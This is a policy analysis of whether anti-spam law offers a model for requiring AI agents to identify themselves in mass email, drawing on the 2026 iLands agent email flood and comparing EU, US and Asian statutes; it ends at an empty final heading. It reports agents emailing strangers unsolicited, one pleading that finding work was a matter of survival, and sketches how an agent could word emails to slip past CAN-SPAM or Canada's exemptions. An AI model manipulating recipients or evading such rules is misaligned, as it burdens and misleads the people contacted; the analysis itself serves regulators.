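# Anti-spam law as a precedent for requiring AI systems to identify themselves in mass messages

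## Spam, AI outreach and three kinds of rule

Spam is unsolicited messages sent in bulk, usually to sell something. Governments began to pass laws against it around 2000, and those laws use three kinds of rule: the sender must get consent before writing, the sender must stop when told to, or the message must carry a label that shows what it is. Some lawmakers now want AI systems to identify themselves when they contact people in bulk. That proposal closely resembles the labeling rule, so the history of spam law offers some evidence of how well it might work.

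The drafters of the early spam laws pictured a person or company sending one advertisement to many addresses. In the summer of 2026, AI agents became noticeable as a different kind of sender. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, such as finding addresses and sending email, without approval of each step.

### The iLands emails

iLands is an agent platform, meaning a company that hosts agents and gives them tools such as email accounts. Its users create agents with names and personalities; the person who sets an agent running is its operator. Running an agent uses up tokens, priced at 1,000 to the dollar, as Codega (2026), in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, explains. Agents can look for paid work to cover the cost, and in August and September many of them looked for it by emailing strangers.

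One early account is *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* by JayJay, the founder of DB Pro, a program for working with databases. JayJay describes leaving a comment on 18 August in a thread of more than a thousand comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. By the end of the month, two agents had found the comment, read the DB Pro website, located an email address and written to it. One, from a company called iLands, offered a report on competing products within 48 hours for $20. The other, from Organ, asked whether DB Pro's 40% discount was making up for weak marketing. Both said they were AI.

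Journalists and academics got far more. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), by the freelance writer Ernie Smith, reports over a dozen pitches in three days, most offering research for around $25. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026), published by the news site Futurism, reports more than a dozen in six weeks that announced an "AI agent" in the subject line. One agent, Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child, wrote that its token budget made finding work a matter of survival. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, a New York University philosopher who studies AI consciousness, estimated receiving about 40 iLands emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning Sebo's research, and most went on to ask for money or offer paid work.

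The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said a review had found no instruction from the platform and no human coordination behind the emails. If that is right, many agents separately chose the same promising recipient. Tang added an unsubscribe option and said the company was still working on limiting sending rates and stopping several agents from writing to the same person. Koebler confirmed that the new link let a recipient refuse either a single email or everything from iLands.

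Nobody outside the company knows how many emails the agents sent. The platform's home page, iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network*, listed 77,508 active agents on 23 October 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many emails they sent. The other figures are recipients' own rough counts. The Tedium article alone gives three different counts, as an iLands agent posting as favour_ilands pointed out in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*.

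### Honest and still unwanted

Most of the iLands emails in these accounts would pass a simple disclosure rule because they identified the sender as an AI agent, either in the subject line or in a closing line. JayJay gave the two agents credit for this and preferred their emails to automated ones made to look like handwritten notes. The emails were still an intrusion. JayJay observes that disclosing that a sales call is recorded doesn't make it more welcome.

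An AI message can draw the same complaint even when nothing is being sold. In an earlier case, Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, received a note thanking him for his contributions to computing. It was signed with the name of an AI model in AI Village, a project in which a non-profit gives AI agents computers and open-ended goals. The note contained no request and was openly from an AI, but Willison recounts that Pike did not appreciate it.

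Other recipients object to concealment. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) describes a sharp rise in promotional email that seemed to come from a prompt something like "find 500 writers and video-makers, write each a custom note, and send it from my own account". Sloan calls these emails "fundamentally dishonest" because they feign a personal interest in the recipient's work. A disclosure rule addresses much of Sloan's complaint but almost none of JayJay's.

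Recipients can also miss a disclosure. The email that Codega describes reached Rascal News, a site about tabletop games, on 11 September and stated that its author, Valdris, was an iLands agent. Five days later a staff member replied to explain the site's policy against AI work, but had not realised that Valdris was not a person. A message can also disclose that an AI wrote it without identifying the AI's operator. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reprints an email from an agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its operator had forbidden it to claim to be human or to use the operator's identity. Someone harmed by such an email would know that an AI had written it but might not know whom to hold responsible.

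Some recipients were glad to hear from an agent. iLands advertises the case of Pip, an agent that wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin looking for work and got a paid commission. The company picked its best stories, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they show that a ban on first contact would block some messages that recipients welcome.

### Three questions a law can ask

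In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo examines an email in which an iLands agent called Christopher criticised the positioning of Kgomo's publishing tool and ended with the assurance that "no is a complete answer". Kgomo asks whether the criticism was relevant, whether anyone had invited it, and whether the sender would respect a refusal. Spam law has rules about invitation, refusal and what a message must state, but it mostly does not regulate relevance.

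An opt-in rule forbids even the first message unless the recipient has agreed to it beforehand. If such a rule covered that kind of message, all 40 of the emails to Sebo would have been unlawful, and so would Pip's to Shevlin. Opt-in laws usually include an exception, called a soft opt-in, that lets a business write to its existing customers about similar goods until they object.

An opt-out rule allows messages until the recipient tells the sender to stop, so its effect depends on who counts as the sender. If each agent is a separate sender, Sebo could refuse one and still hear from the next 39, because each would be writing for the first time. If the platform is the sender, one refusal stops all the agents, which is what the second choice on the new iLands link offers. A do-not-contact registry, a central list of people or domains that covered senders must not contact, avoids this problem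 by letting people refuse all those senders at once.

Labelling and disclosure rules allow the sender to write but regulate what the message contains. A label is a fixed mark, classically "ADV:" in the subject line, that tells the reader or a filter that the message is an advertisement. An AI disclosure states that the message comes from an AI system. These are different facts, since a person can send an advertisement and an AI system can send a thank-you note. But both kinds of rule reduce the number of messages only if somebody uses the information to delete, filter or refuse them, or if senders give up because they expect that.

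The iLands emails to JayJay and Kgomo ended with the same line, "Sent by an AI agent on iLands." The identical wording suggests that the platform's software adds it. If so, a platform can include a uniform disclosure with almost no effort. Recipients can already filter for the line.

### The main statutes

Most countries combine these elements, so that "opt-in country" or "opt-out country" describes only the main rule.

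| Law | Main rule for email | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| United States, CAN-SPAM Act (2003) | Opt-out | Notice that the message is an advertisement, in no fixed form; postal address; ban on false headers and deceptive subject lines; power to create a registry |
| European Union, ePrivacy Directive (2002) | Opt-in for individuals | Soft opt-in for existing customers; ban on hiding the sender's identity; working address for objections |
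| Canada, anti-spam law (in force 2014) | Opt-in, with express or implied consent | Sender's identity and contact details; unsubscribe mechanism |
| Australia, Spam Act (2003) | Opt-in, with express or inferred consent | Sender's identity and contact details; unsubscribe mechanism; limits on address-harvesting software |
| Singapore, Spam Control Act (2007) | Opt-out, for messages sent in bulk | "ADV" label in the subject line; sender's contact details |
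| Japan, law on specified electronic mail (2002) | Opt-out with a label at first; opt-in since 2008 | Sender's name and contact details; right to opt out later |
| South Korea, Network Act | Opt-out with a label at first; opt-in for email since 2014 | Advertisement label, kept after the change; sender's details; right to opt out later |

CAN-SPAM mixes different kinds of rule. Its main rule is opt-out, but a single paragraph of the U.S. Code requires commercial email to include an identifier, an opt-out and a physical address. The identifier is a weak label. *Federal Privacy Laws*, a summary by Wisconsin's consumer agency, DATCP, notes that the act prescribes no standard method of labelling, so filters can't rely on a fixed phrase. The opt-out terms are more exact. The FTC, which enforces the act, tells businesses that an opt-out must work for at least 30 days after the message is sent and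 that they must honour a request within ten business days. They may not charge for it or require more than a reply or a visit to one web page.

Japan and South Korea are the most useful entries for comparing the models because each tried opt-out with a compulsory label and then moved to opt-in. The European entry is a directive, which sets out what member states' own laws must achieve, so details differ from country to country. Each state decides how far to protect companies, as opposed to individuals, from unsolicited email.

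### How email travels

All of these laws assume that someone can work out who sent a message. Email makes that harder than it looks.

Suppose an agent writes to a professor. The sending mail server looks up the university's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, in the internet's public directory of names to find which machine accepts its mail. The two servers then communicate using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). The sending server gives a return address, names the recipient and transmits the message, including the "From" line that the professor will see. The university's server can refuse the message. If it accepts the message, a filter usually sends it to the inbox or the junk folder.

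SMTP, the basic email protocol, doesn't check the return address or the "From" line. A sender can write any name in either, just as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. Its designers in the early 1980s were connecting a small number of institutions that largely trusted one another. Spammers later heavily exploited the lack of checks.

Email authentication, which checks that a message really comes from the domain it names, closes part of this gap. The three standard checks are SPF, DKIM and DMARC. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server verifies against a key that the domain publishes. A valid signature also proves that nobody has altered the signed parts on the way. DMARC requires the domain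 in the "From" line, which the reader sees, to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

A message that passes these checks therefore comes from servers that the named domain's owner has authorised. That helps with iLands, whose agents wrote to Smith from addresses at iLands.app, because a mail provider can rely on the domain name to limit or block the whole platform. The checks do not identify the person behind the domain, and anyone can register a new domain cheaply and authenticate it properly. They also do not distinguish people from machines. If an agent uses its operator's own account, as in the prompt that Sloan imagines, the checks confirm only the account's domain. Nylas, which sells mailboxes for agents, describes them in its documentation as "indistinguishable from a human-operated account" to anyone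 dealing with them.

Authentic mail can also be used in an attack. In subscription bombing, the attacker signs a victim's address up to large numbers of mailing lists, so that emails from real organisations flood the inbox. In *Subscription Bombing*, Payer and Wüest (2026) analysed 24 such campaigns, which delivered 46,970 unwanted but individually benign emails, an average of nearly 2,000 per campaign.

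Besides "From" and "Subject", an email can carry header fields that readers normally never see but software can act on. Many newsletters already include one that mail programs turn into an unsubscribe button. A similar field could state that an AI system sent the message. This would be a machine-readable mark, meaning a disclosure that software can detect. Authentication could show which domain's owner had vouched for the mark, but it could not expose a sender who left the mark out.

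### Cheap to send, costly to read

Bulk email is profitable whenever the response rate multiplied by the profit per response exceeds the cost of a message. If a message costs a tenth of a cent and each sale brings in $20, one sale per 20,000 messages covers the cost of sending them. This calculation leaves out the recipients' time. If each of the 500 people on Sloan's imagined list spends twenty seconds deciding to ignore the email, they lose nearly three hours in total, while the sender has only typed one prompt.

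Traditional spam was cheap to send because every copy was the same. JayJay argues that tailored emails had a natural limit, because a person needed a few minutes to read a website and write something specific. AI agents remove most of that limit. An AI-written email probably still costs more to produce than another copy of a template, but far less than having a person write one. Kgomo adds that good tailoring makes things worse for recipients, who can dismiss a generic pitch within half a sentence but have to give some thought to a plausible criticism of their own work. Individually written messages also contain fewer repeated phrases for a filter to catch, and make it harder to decide when separate emails count as one bulk mailing.

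Lack of profit seems to do little to stop spam on iLands, although spam is usually expected to end when it no longer makes money. Koebler (2026), in *Viral AI Agents Are Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are*, deliberately did not opt out and reports still getting several emails a day in December. Many came from agents that said they had earned nothing, and one said that all its tokens had come from its owner. An operator who runs an agent as a hobby may keep paying to send messages that no business would send.

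Agents can also answer replies immediately. Replies to older bulk mail went either to nobody or to a person, who had time for only so many conversations. An agent can keep up a tailored exchange with everyone who responds, so a disclosure in the first email may be far back in the thread by the time money comes up. The same ability could make it easier to refuse, since an agent can understand "please stop" however the recipient words it. Valdris wrote in its public log that "*Rascal News* said no today." But that entry was in the memory of one agent, on a platform with tens of thousands of others.

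## What the law already requires of AI systems that contact people

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, generally requires AI systems to identify themselves to the people they deal with. It took effect on 2 August 2026, about two weeks before JayJay left the comment that prompted emails from two agents. The United States has no such federal rule for email. Several states have passed disclosure laws, but legislators wrote most of them for chatbots, and they apply poorly to unsolicited email.

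For example, an AI agent might find a dental practice's address on its website, write a pitch for booking software and send it without anyone checking the text. In this case, the practice did not ask for the email and nobody there replies. EU law usually requires such an email to disclose that it comes from an AI system, but the state laws of California, Utah, Maine and New York probably do not.

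### Who must disclose under Article 50(1)

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording of the Act's disclosure rule. The first paragraph requires providers to design any AI system "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people learn they are interacting with AI. The duty doesn't apply when this is obvious or when the law authorises the system for detecting or prosecuting crime. It applies regardless of how many messages are sent or whether they sell anything, so it covers a thank-you note like the one Rob Pike received as well as a sales pitch.

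A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. For an agent platform such as iLands, the provider is most likely the platform itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the rules also cover providers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. They make an allowance for a foreign provider that could not have foreseen its output reaching the EU, but a platform whose agents email strangers around the world would have trouble relying on it.

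The operator is usually a "deployer" under the act, meaning someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for purely personal purposes. Deployers have no duty under Article 50(1). If an operator tells an agent to pose as a human and it obeys, the provider may be in breach for having built an agent that does so, but the operator has not breached Article 50(1). The exemption for personal use covers only deployers' duties, so a platform must build in the disclosure even for hobbyists.

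A company that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. Article 50 applies to open-source systems too, but not to people who publish only components, such as a model or a tool. Someone who connects a downloaded model to a mail program probably becomes the provider of the resulting system. The model's developer has no obligations under Article 50 for the model alone, although the Commission encourages developers to build transparency measures into their models.

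### Whether an unanswered email is an interaction

Article 50(1) applies only to systems meant to interact, and the act doesn't define "interact". The European Commission's guidelines do, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning. Under the guidelines, an interactive system must be capable of a two-way exchange, in which people give it input and it responds to that input. The Commission's shorter question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, calls for a "genuine two-way exchange". Someone who read only that page could conclude that a cold email is not an interaction until somebody answers it.

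That reading is hard to defend for an agent with a working mailbox. The rule depends on what the system can do, so it should still apply when one recipient doesn't reply. The European Commission also says that a human doesn't have to start the interaction, and that AI content can count if it elicits a human response. It lists managing correspondence among the tasks that bring agents under the rule. One of its examples of proper disclosure is an agent's email with an AI label at the top.

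Article 50(5) also requires that people get the information no later than the "first interaction or exposure". If the first email starts the interaction, disclosing only in a reply is too late.

So the pitch to the dental practice needs a disclosure if the agent can read and answer replies. If the software instead writes and sends the same pitch from a no-reply address and can't receive answers, Article 50(1) probably doesn't apply, because the software isn't capable of a two-way exchange. The exemption would hold however many emails it sent. This is the main gap in the EU rule for bulk email, and it is perverse, because a sender who refuses all replies has to disclose less than one who accepts them.

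The Commission also excludes from the rule messages that a person writes with AI help and then sends. The person must have properly reviewed and sent the output, not just had the chance to review it, and must be the main party to the conversation. The prompt that Sloan imagines wouldn't qualify for this exclusion, because the AI sends all 500 notes itself, even though it sends them from a person's account. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if the person glances at each draft and presses send, because the Commission doesn't define how much checking counts as proper review in this setting.

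Article 50(1) protects business recipients because it applies to natural persons, and the person who opens a company's mail is one. According to the Commission, a provider that can't tell in advance whether its agent will meet a human must build the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a human is reasonably likely, including where the human acts for a company. The receptionist at the dental practice is therefore covered. Messages that only another AI system will process are exempt, but a sender who writes to a general office address can rarely be sure that no human will read the message.

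The "obvious" exception is unlikely to help either. AI use must be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, and the Commission wants "almost no doubt left" in that person's mind. It notes that people may know chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one. The exception is easier to use with a specialised audience, and the Commission's examples include coding assistants for professional developers and in-house tools for trained staff. A cold email that reads as if a salesperson wrote it is very different from these. At Rascal News, a staff member overlooked even an explicit disclosure.

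### What the disclosure must contain

Article 50(1) requires disclosure only that the person is interacting with an AI system. The Commission adds that an agent should disclose on whose behalf it is acting. This would be valuable in practice, but it is not in the act's text, and a provider could argue in court that the Commission has gone beyond that text. The email that Schneier reprints disclosed the AI but not its operator, which may be enough under the act's wording but is incomplete by the Commission's standard.

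The iLands emails end with the line "Sent by an AI agent on iLands", which has the same weakness because it names the platform and not the operator. Its position is also a risk, because a disclosure must be clear and distinguishable, and the Commission considers that it fails if people can easily miss it under normal conditions. The line might pass in a short email, but that is doubtful in a long one where it appears below a signature and an unsubscribe link.

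The Commission also rules out several cheaper methods when a provider uses them alone:

- a notice in the terms and conditions or behind a link
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a purely technical statement, such as one that the system uses large language models
- metadata or a watermark that the reader can't see

One prominent notice before the first interaction is enough in most cases. The Commission expects reminders where the risk of misleading people is higher, as in financial advice, and where people need to keep control over an agent's actions. An agent must also disclose that it is an AI when somebody asks or seems confused about it. If a reply shows that the writer thinks the agent is a person, the agent must correct the mistake, even if its first email included the notice.

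### Marks for software to read

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated, whether or not the system interacts with anyone. The Commission applies this to agents whenever their actions produce content that people can perceive, but not to their internal reasoning or to web requests. The pitch to the dental practice therefore needs a mark even if it comes from the no-reply software, but the recipient can't see that mark.

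The exceptions are narrow. The duty doesn't apply to correcting the grammar of a human draft or translating it, but it does apply to rewriting the draft in a way that changes its style and meaning. The exemption for "business to business applications" doesn't cover emails to other businesses, such as sales emails. It covers only strictly technical output that a limited group of people inside the organisation will see and that nobody intends to share outside.

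A mark helps the recipient little unless software checks for it. Providers must offer a way to detect marks, and the Commission prefers public standards that anyone can build into their own tools. But it interprets the "first exposure" deadline as the moment a person chooses to check the content, which a receptionist who suspects nothing will never do. A mail service could check automatically, but Article 50 doesn't require it to. The Commission only encourages companies that merely transmit content to preserve the marks.

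The mark also won't reveal who sent the email. The Commission explains that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. A rule on bulk messages would need a separate requirement to let software recognise the responsible operator.

Article 50(2) doesn't prescribe a format. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June 2026, offers methods that providers may adopt voluntarily. According to the law firm PLMJ, these include digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Both are awkward for email. Metadata attached to a file may be lost when someone pastes the text into a message. A text watermark is typically a statistical pattern in the choice of words, and a hundred-word pitch has few words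 in which to embed one. The act requires robust marking only as far as it is technically feasible, so a provider may be able to argue that it requires less for short plain text.

The code covers only the marking and labelling of content. It has no section on telling people that they are interacting with AI, so providers have no agreed wording or placement for an Article 50(1) notice in an email.

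### Text on matters of public interest

Article 50(3) concerns emotion recognition and sorting people by biometric data, which ordinary email doesn't involve. Article 50(4) is more relevant and, unlike the duties above, binds deployers. They must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

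This paragraph of the law does not cover the dental pitch. The Commission considers a text published when an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, and it excludes private correspondence, even for professional purposes. Its examples also exclude advertising copy, unless it makes claims about matters such as health or consumer safety.

Bulk political email is harder to classify as published or private. An AI-written election newsletter that anyone can subscribe to looks much like a publication, but a million individually written letters to chosen voters look more like correspondence, even though they might influence more people. The guidelines don't settle how to treat such letters, and the argument that a message is private gets stronger the more an AI system tailors it.

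The same paragraph requires deployers to label deepfakes, a duty the Commission reads broadly. A realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist can count as a deepfake, because such a person could plausibly exist. An operator who acts professionally and gives an agent a photorealistic portrait may therefore have to label the portrait but not the email's text. Yun's childlike profile picture would raise this question if it was realistic enough.

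### Dates and penalties

All of Article 50 now applies. The EU amended the AI Act shortly before the August start date, in a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply with Article 50(2), so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. The delay covered only machine-readable marking, so during the autumn an older agent could lawfully send emails without a mark, but its provider already had to ensure that it identified itself to people as AI.

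Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the limit is whichever is lower. A platform with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face at most €60,000. This lower limit may matter a good deal because a small company can run a very large number of agents. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office handles systems whose provider also supplies the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Anyone who believes a provider has broken the rules can complain.

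Disclosing that an email comes from an AI system doesn't make the email lawful in other respects. Article 50(6) of the EU AI Act leaves other transparency duties in place, and a correctly labelled sales email can still break a member state's rule on consent.

### California's BOT Act

California passed its BOT Act much earlier, in 2018, when lawmakers were worried about automated accounts on social networks. The Act took effect in July 2019. It defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. The Act prohibits using a bot to communicate or interact online with a person in California if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The user must also be doing so to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence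 a vote. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

Parts of this act fit the unanswered email better than the EU rule does. A sender can "communicate" without getting a reply, and the act's definition of a person includes companies, so the dental practice could be a victim. The act's other conditions are harder to meet.

The act may not cover private email, because it defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, such as a social network. An agent that works from its operator's own account may also fall outside the act's definition of a bot, because a person may be responsible for much of what that account does.

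The biggest obstacle is intent. If the pitch carries a human name and describes the booking software accurately, the sender has misled the practice about who wrote the email but hasn't deceived it about the content, and the act seems to require both. A sender who never considers disclosure has no intent to mislead. The act therefore works mainly as an extra prohibition on fraud, with disclosure as a defence, rather than as a general duty to disclose.

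The act's ban on deceptive bots applies regardless of a platform's size, because it relies on a definition of "online" that contains no threshold. The act does define an "online platform" as one with at least 10 million monthly visitors or users in the United States, but it uses that term to state that service providers of such platforms have no duty under the act.

AB 410, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed replacing the intent test with a duty to disclose that a bot is a bot when it first communicates with someone. That would suit unsolicited messages far better, if the definitions also covered private email.

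### Utah, Maine and New York

Three other states chose quite different triggers.

| Law | Trigger | Timing | What the person must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, AI disclosure rules as amended in 2025 | A supplier uses generative AI to interact with an individual in a consumer transaction, and the individual clearly asks about it | On request; at the start for high-risk interactions in licensed occupations | That they are interacting with generative AI and not a human |
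| Maine, chatbot law of 2025 | A business uses a chatbot or other computer technology in trade with a consumer, in a way that could make a reasonable consumer believe it is human | No fixed moment, but the notice must be clear and conspicuous | That they are not engaging with a human being |
| New York, AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | An operator offers a system that remembers users and keeps up a personal, emotional dialogue with them | At the start, though not more than once a day, and every three hours in long sessions | That they are not communicating with a human |

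Utah's general rule requires disclosure only when a consumer asks whether a person is writing, so it can't apply to an unanswered email. It could apply to the sender's next message if the consumer replies with that question. Utah also protects businesses from enforcement if their AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout, which gives cautious senders a reason to disclose early without requiring them to.

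Maine's law comes closest to covering a cold email. It can require disclosure even if the recipient doesn't ask for it and the sender doesn't intend to deceive, and the state's consumer law counts advertising as part of trade. A sales email sent to someone at home would probably need a notice if it could pass for one written by a person. But the law protects consumers, and a dental practice choosing booking software isn't one, so an AI agent could send the same email to a dentist's home and to the practice and have to disclose only in the email to the home.

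New York's companion law concerns emotional reliance on chatbots, so it does not cover AI sales agents. Since June 2026, the state has also required advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, but that rule does not apply to text-only emails because they have no performers.

At the federal level, CAN-SPAM's requirements are the same whether a human or a machine wrote the email, and the restrictions on AI voices apply to phone calls. An AI agent can therefore send an honest sales email to an American business and comply with all these laws without mentioning AI.

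### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI products to tell users in advance that the product runs on AI and to label its output as AI-generated. When the product is an agent, the advance notice goes to the operator, who already knows. The label could reach the dental practice if it stayed attached to the email, but the AI company must apply it, not the customer who uses the product to write to people. The maximum fine, for failing to give the advance notice, is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

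China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both a visible label on much AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. In text, the visible label can go at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between. A provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps records for at least six months. People who post AI-generated content on online platforms must declare it, and the platforms check the metadata for signs of AI. These rules work best for content published through a platform. A sales email goes straight to one recipient, and a mail provider probably does not count as a platform with a duty to check.

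## Deciding which messages the rule covers and who counts as the sender

Most of the American disclosure laws define their terms in ways that exclude unsolicited email, and a new rule could do the same. Its drafters must decide which purposes count, how many messages make a bulk mailing, how much of the work the AI must have done, and who is responsible. Spam laws offer wording for all of these except the degree of automation, which they mostly don't address.

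### Which purposes count

CAN-SPAM covers an email only if its "primary purpose" is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. The FTC's regulation on that phrase, eCFR's *Primary purpose*, deals mainly with emails that combine promotion with other content. Such an email is commercial if a reasonable recipient would conclude from the subject line that it is an advertisement. Otherwise, the classification usually depends on where in the body the promotion appears, how much of the email it fills and how much colour and type draw attention to it.

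When an email combines information about an existing order or account with advertising, whether the regulation treats it as commercial depends on which comes first. The FTC compares two emails with the subject line "Your Account Statement". The first opens with a shipment and a payment deadline and closes with a line about new widgets. The second opens with a widget sale and closes with news of the order. Only the second is likely to be commercial.

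Canada's anti-spam law, Justice Canada's *An Act to promote the efficiency and adaptability of the Canadian economy* (2010), uses a wider test. It covers a message if it is reasonable to conclude from the content, links and contact details that encouraging commercial activity is "its purpose, or one of its purposes". An activity can be commercial even if nobody expects a profit, so this definition would suit a rule that covers AI agents that earn nothing.

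Koebler describes the iLands emails in enough detail to apply both tests to them. No court has ruled on these emails, so the answers below are only the likely ones.

| Message | CAN-SPAM | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to fact-check an article for $20 | Covered | Covered |
| Remarks on the recipient's research, then an offer of paid work | Probably covered, depending on the subject line and the space given to the offer | Covered |
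| Request for a donation, with nothing offered in return | Probably not covered | Unclear, since a gift may not be a commercial activity |
| Tip for a news story about how little agents sell | Probably not covered | Covered only if it also promotes someone's services |
| Question about AI embodiment and nothing else | Not covered | Not covered |

An agent could exploit the American test by writing three paragraphs about a professor's latest paper, mentioning only the paper in the subject line, and adding one sentence about its own rates. Canada's test would cover the message because of that sentence.

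The donation requests are harder to classify. They ask for money but advertise nothing, and in a footnote to its regulation, reproduced in LegalFix's *Primary purpose*, the FTC says it does not intend to cover non-commercial speech. A link to the agent's paid services might bring a donation request under the Canadian law. But Kablan (2018) argues in *Fighting Spam* that the decisive point is what the sender wants the recipient to do, and that links and contact details don't settle the matter by themselves. A bare link to iLands under a question about embodiment probably doesn't change how the message is classified in either country.

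Canada also exempts a message to someone in business if the message consists "solely of an inquiry or application" related to that business. An agent that offers research to a magazine might call its email an application for freelance work. That argument should fail if the email also advertises a price list, because the email would no longer be "solely" an application, but the agent could avoid this problem by sending the prices in its next message.

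Commercial purpose is a poor test for deciding which messages need an AI disclosure. A philosopher who spends an hour answering a question about consciousness has at least as much interest in knowing that an AI asked it as an editor has in knowing who offered to check facts for $20. Kablan cites a warning from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that a commercial test would leave out a million messages promoting a political or religious idea. According to the same passage, legislators accept that gap because a law on all electronic messages would restrict far more speech. If a country's constitution rules out a general duty, the next best option is to extend Canada's test to any request for money, including gifts. That would still miss messages that only ask a question, as well as the thank-you note to Rob Pike.

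The exceptions for existing customers also need changing. CAN-SPAM exempts messages about an agreed transaction from nearly all its requirements. If an AI disclosure rule copied that exemption, an agent that had won a commission could stop identifying itself as an AI just before the customer paid. The rule should instead follow Canada, which waives only the consent requirement for such messages and still requires the sender's identity and a way to unsubscribe.

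### How many messages make a bulk mailing

CAN-SPAM's main rules have no minimum volume. They cover even a single commercial email, including one sent from one business to another, and each email that violates them carries a maximum penalty of $53,088. Canada's anti-spam law also covers single messages.

Singapore does set a minimum. Under Singapore Statutes Online's *Spam Control Act 2007* (2007), a person sends in bulk by sending, causing or authorising any of the following:

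- more than 100 messages in 24 hours
- more than 1,000 in 30 days
- more than 10,000 in a year

The numbers come from American criminal law. The same three numbers define "multiple" messages in the part of CAN-SPAM that punishes deceptive techniques, such as sending through a hacked computer or falsifying headers (FindLaw, *18 U.S.C. § 1037*). *The Spam Control Act 2007* (Thiagarajan, 2007) traces Singapore's numbers to this law and gives the country's reasons for adopting them: businesses can tell whether the rule applies to them, and one-to-one messages are left alone. A spammer can avoid the rule by sending slightly fewer messages. Singapore's minister can change the numbers by order, without a new act, which would help if AI agents kept their message counts just below the limits.

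Singapore counts only messages with "the same or similar subject matter", a condition that the American definition lacks. The wording need not be identical, so 500 differently written offers of the same research report would probably still count together. The condition works less well when an agent devises a different service for each recipient. The iLands agents offered, among other things, to find errors in out-of-print maps, describe surveillance footage and explain what an AI agent is. A sender could argue that these are separate subjects, and an AI system can vary the subject as easily as the wording. A rule for AI senders should therefore count messages regardless of content, as the American definition does.

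Instead of counting messages, a law can also look at how the sender found the address. Thiagarajan notes that Singapore bans any electronic message, even a single one, to an address that came from address-harvesting software. But the act defines this as software "specifically designed or marketed" for searching out and collecting addresses, so it probably doesn't cover a general-purpose agent that reads a website and finds the contact page. The American provision covers any "automated means", but it applies only if the website had a notice against passing on addresses and the email was already unlawful for another reason.

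### How much of the work the AI did

Suppose a publicist wants 500 critics to review a book. The publicist might choose each critic, ask a chatbot for a draft, correct it and press send. A more automated tool might find the critics and write the 500 emails, while the publicist skims a few and approves the batch with one click. Or the publicist might tell an agent to get the book reviewed, and the agent decides to use email, picks the critics and writes to them unsupervised.

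A rule triggered by any AI-written text would cover all of these, but it would also cover much ordinary correspondence. Readers would learn very little from a notice that appears on most emails. The publicist could also easily avoid the rule by leaving out the notice and claiming to have written the text, and a critic would struggle to disprove that claim.

A rule limited to messages sent without human approval would cover only the agent, and the publicist could escape it by adding a one-click approval step. California's BOT Act has a similar weakness, since someone who edits every opening line can claim to be responsible for a real share of the account's activity. A rule that applies whenever software chooses the recipients would cover the batch tool as well as the agent, but the publicist could avoid it by buying a list of critics and uploading it.

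A better test would exempt an email only if a person chose its recipient and read its text before it was sent. Approving 500 emails with one click would fail this test, and so would emailing a bought list. The test is close to the European Commission's exclusion for messages that a person has properly reviewed, but it defines what the review must consist of. The exemption should apply message by message, so a person who writes the first email and then lets an agent handle the replies would have to disclose the agent from then on.

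Senders could still lie about having read the text, so the rule could require them to keep a record of approvals and prove the exemption if challenged. A log of 500 approvals in five minutes would not be believable, because it allows only 0.6 seconds per email. Spending a minute on each email would take the publicist more than eight hours and remove most of the advantage of automation.

Anti-spam law offers some precedent for holding a company responsible for a message that someone else sends. In the Federal Register (2008), the FTC considered web pages that invite visitors to forward a seller's advertisement to a friend. The visitor types in the friend's address and presses send, but the seller is responsible for the email if it offered the visitor anything in return, even a coupon or an extra entry in a prize draw.

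### Who sent the email

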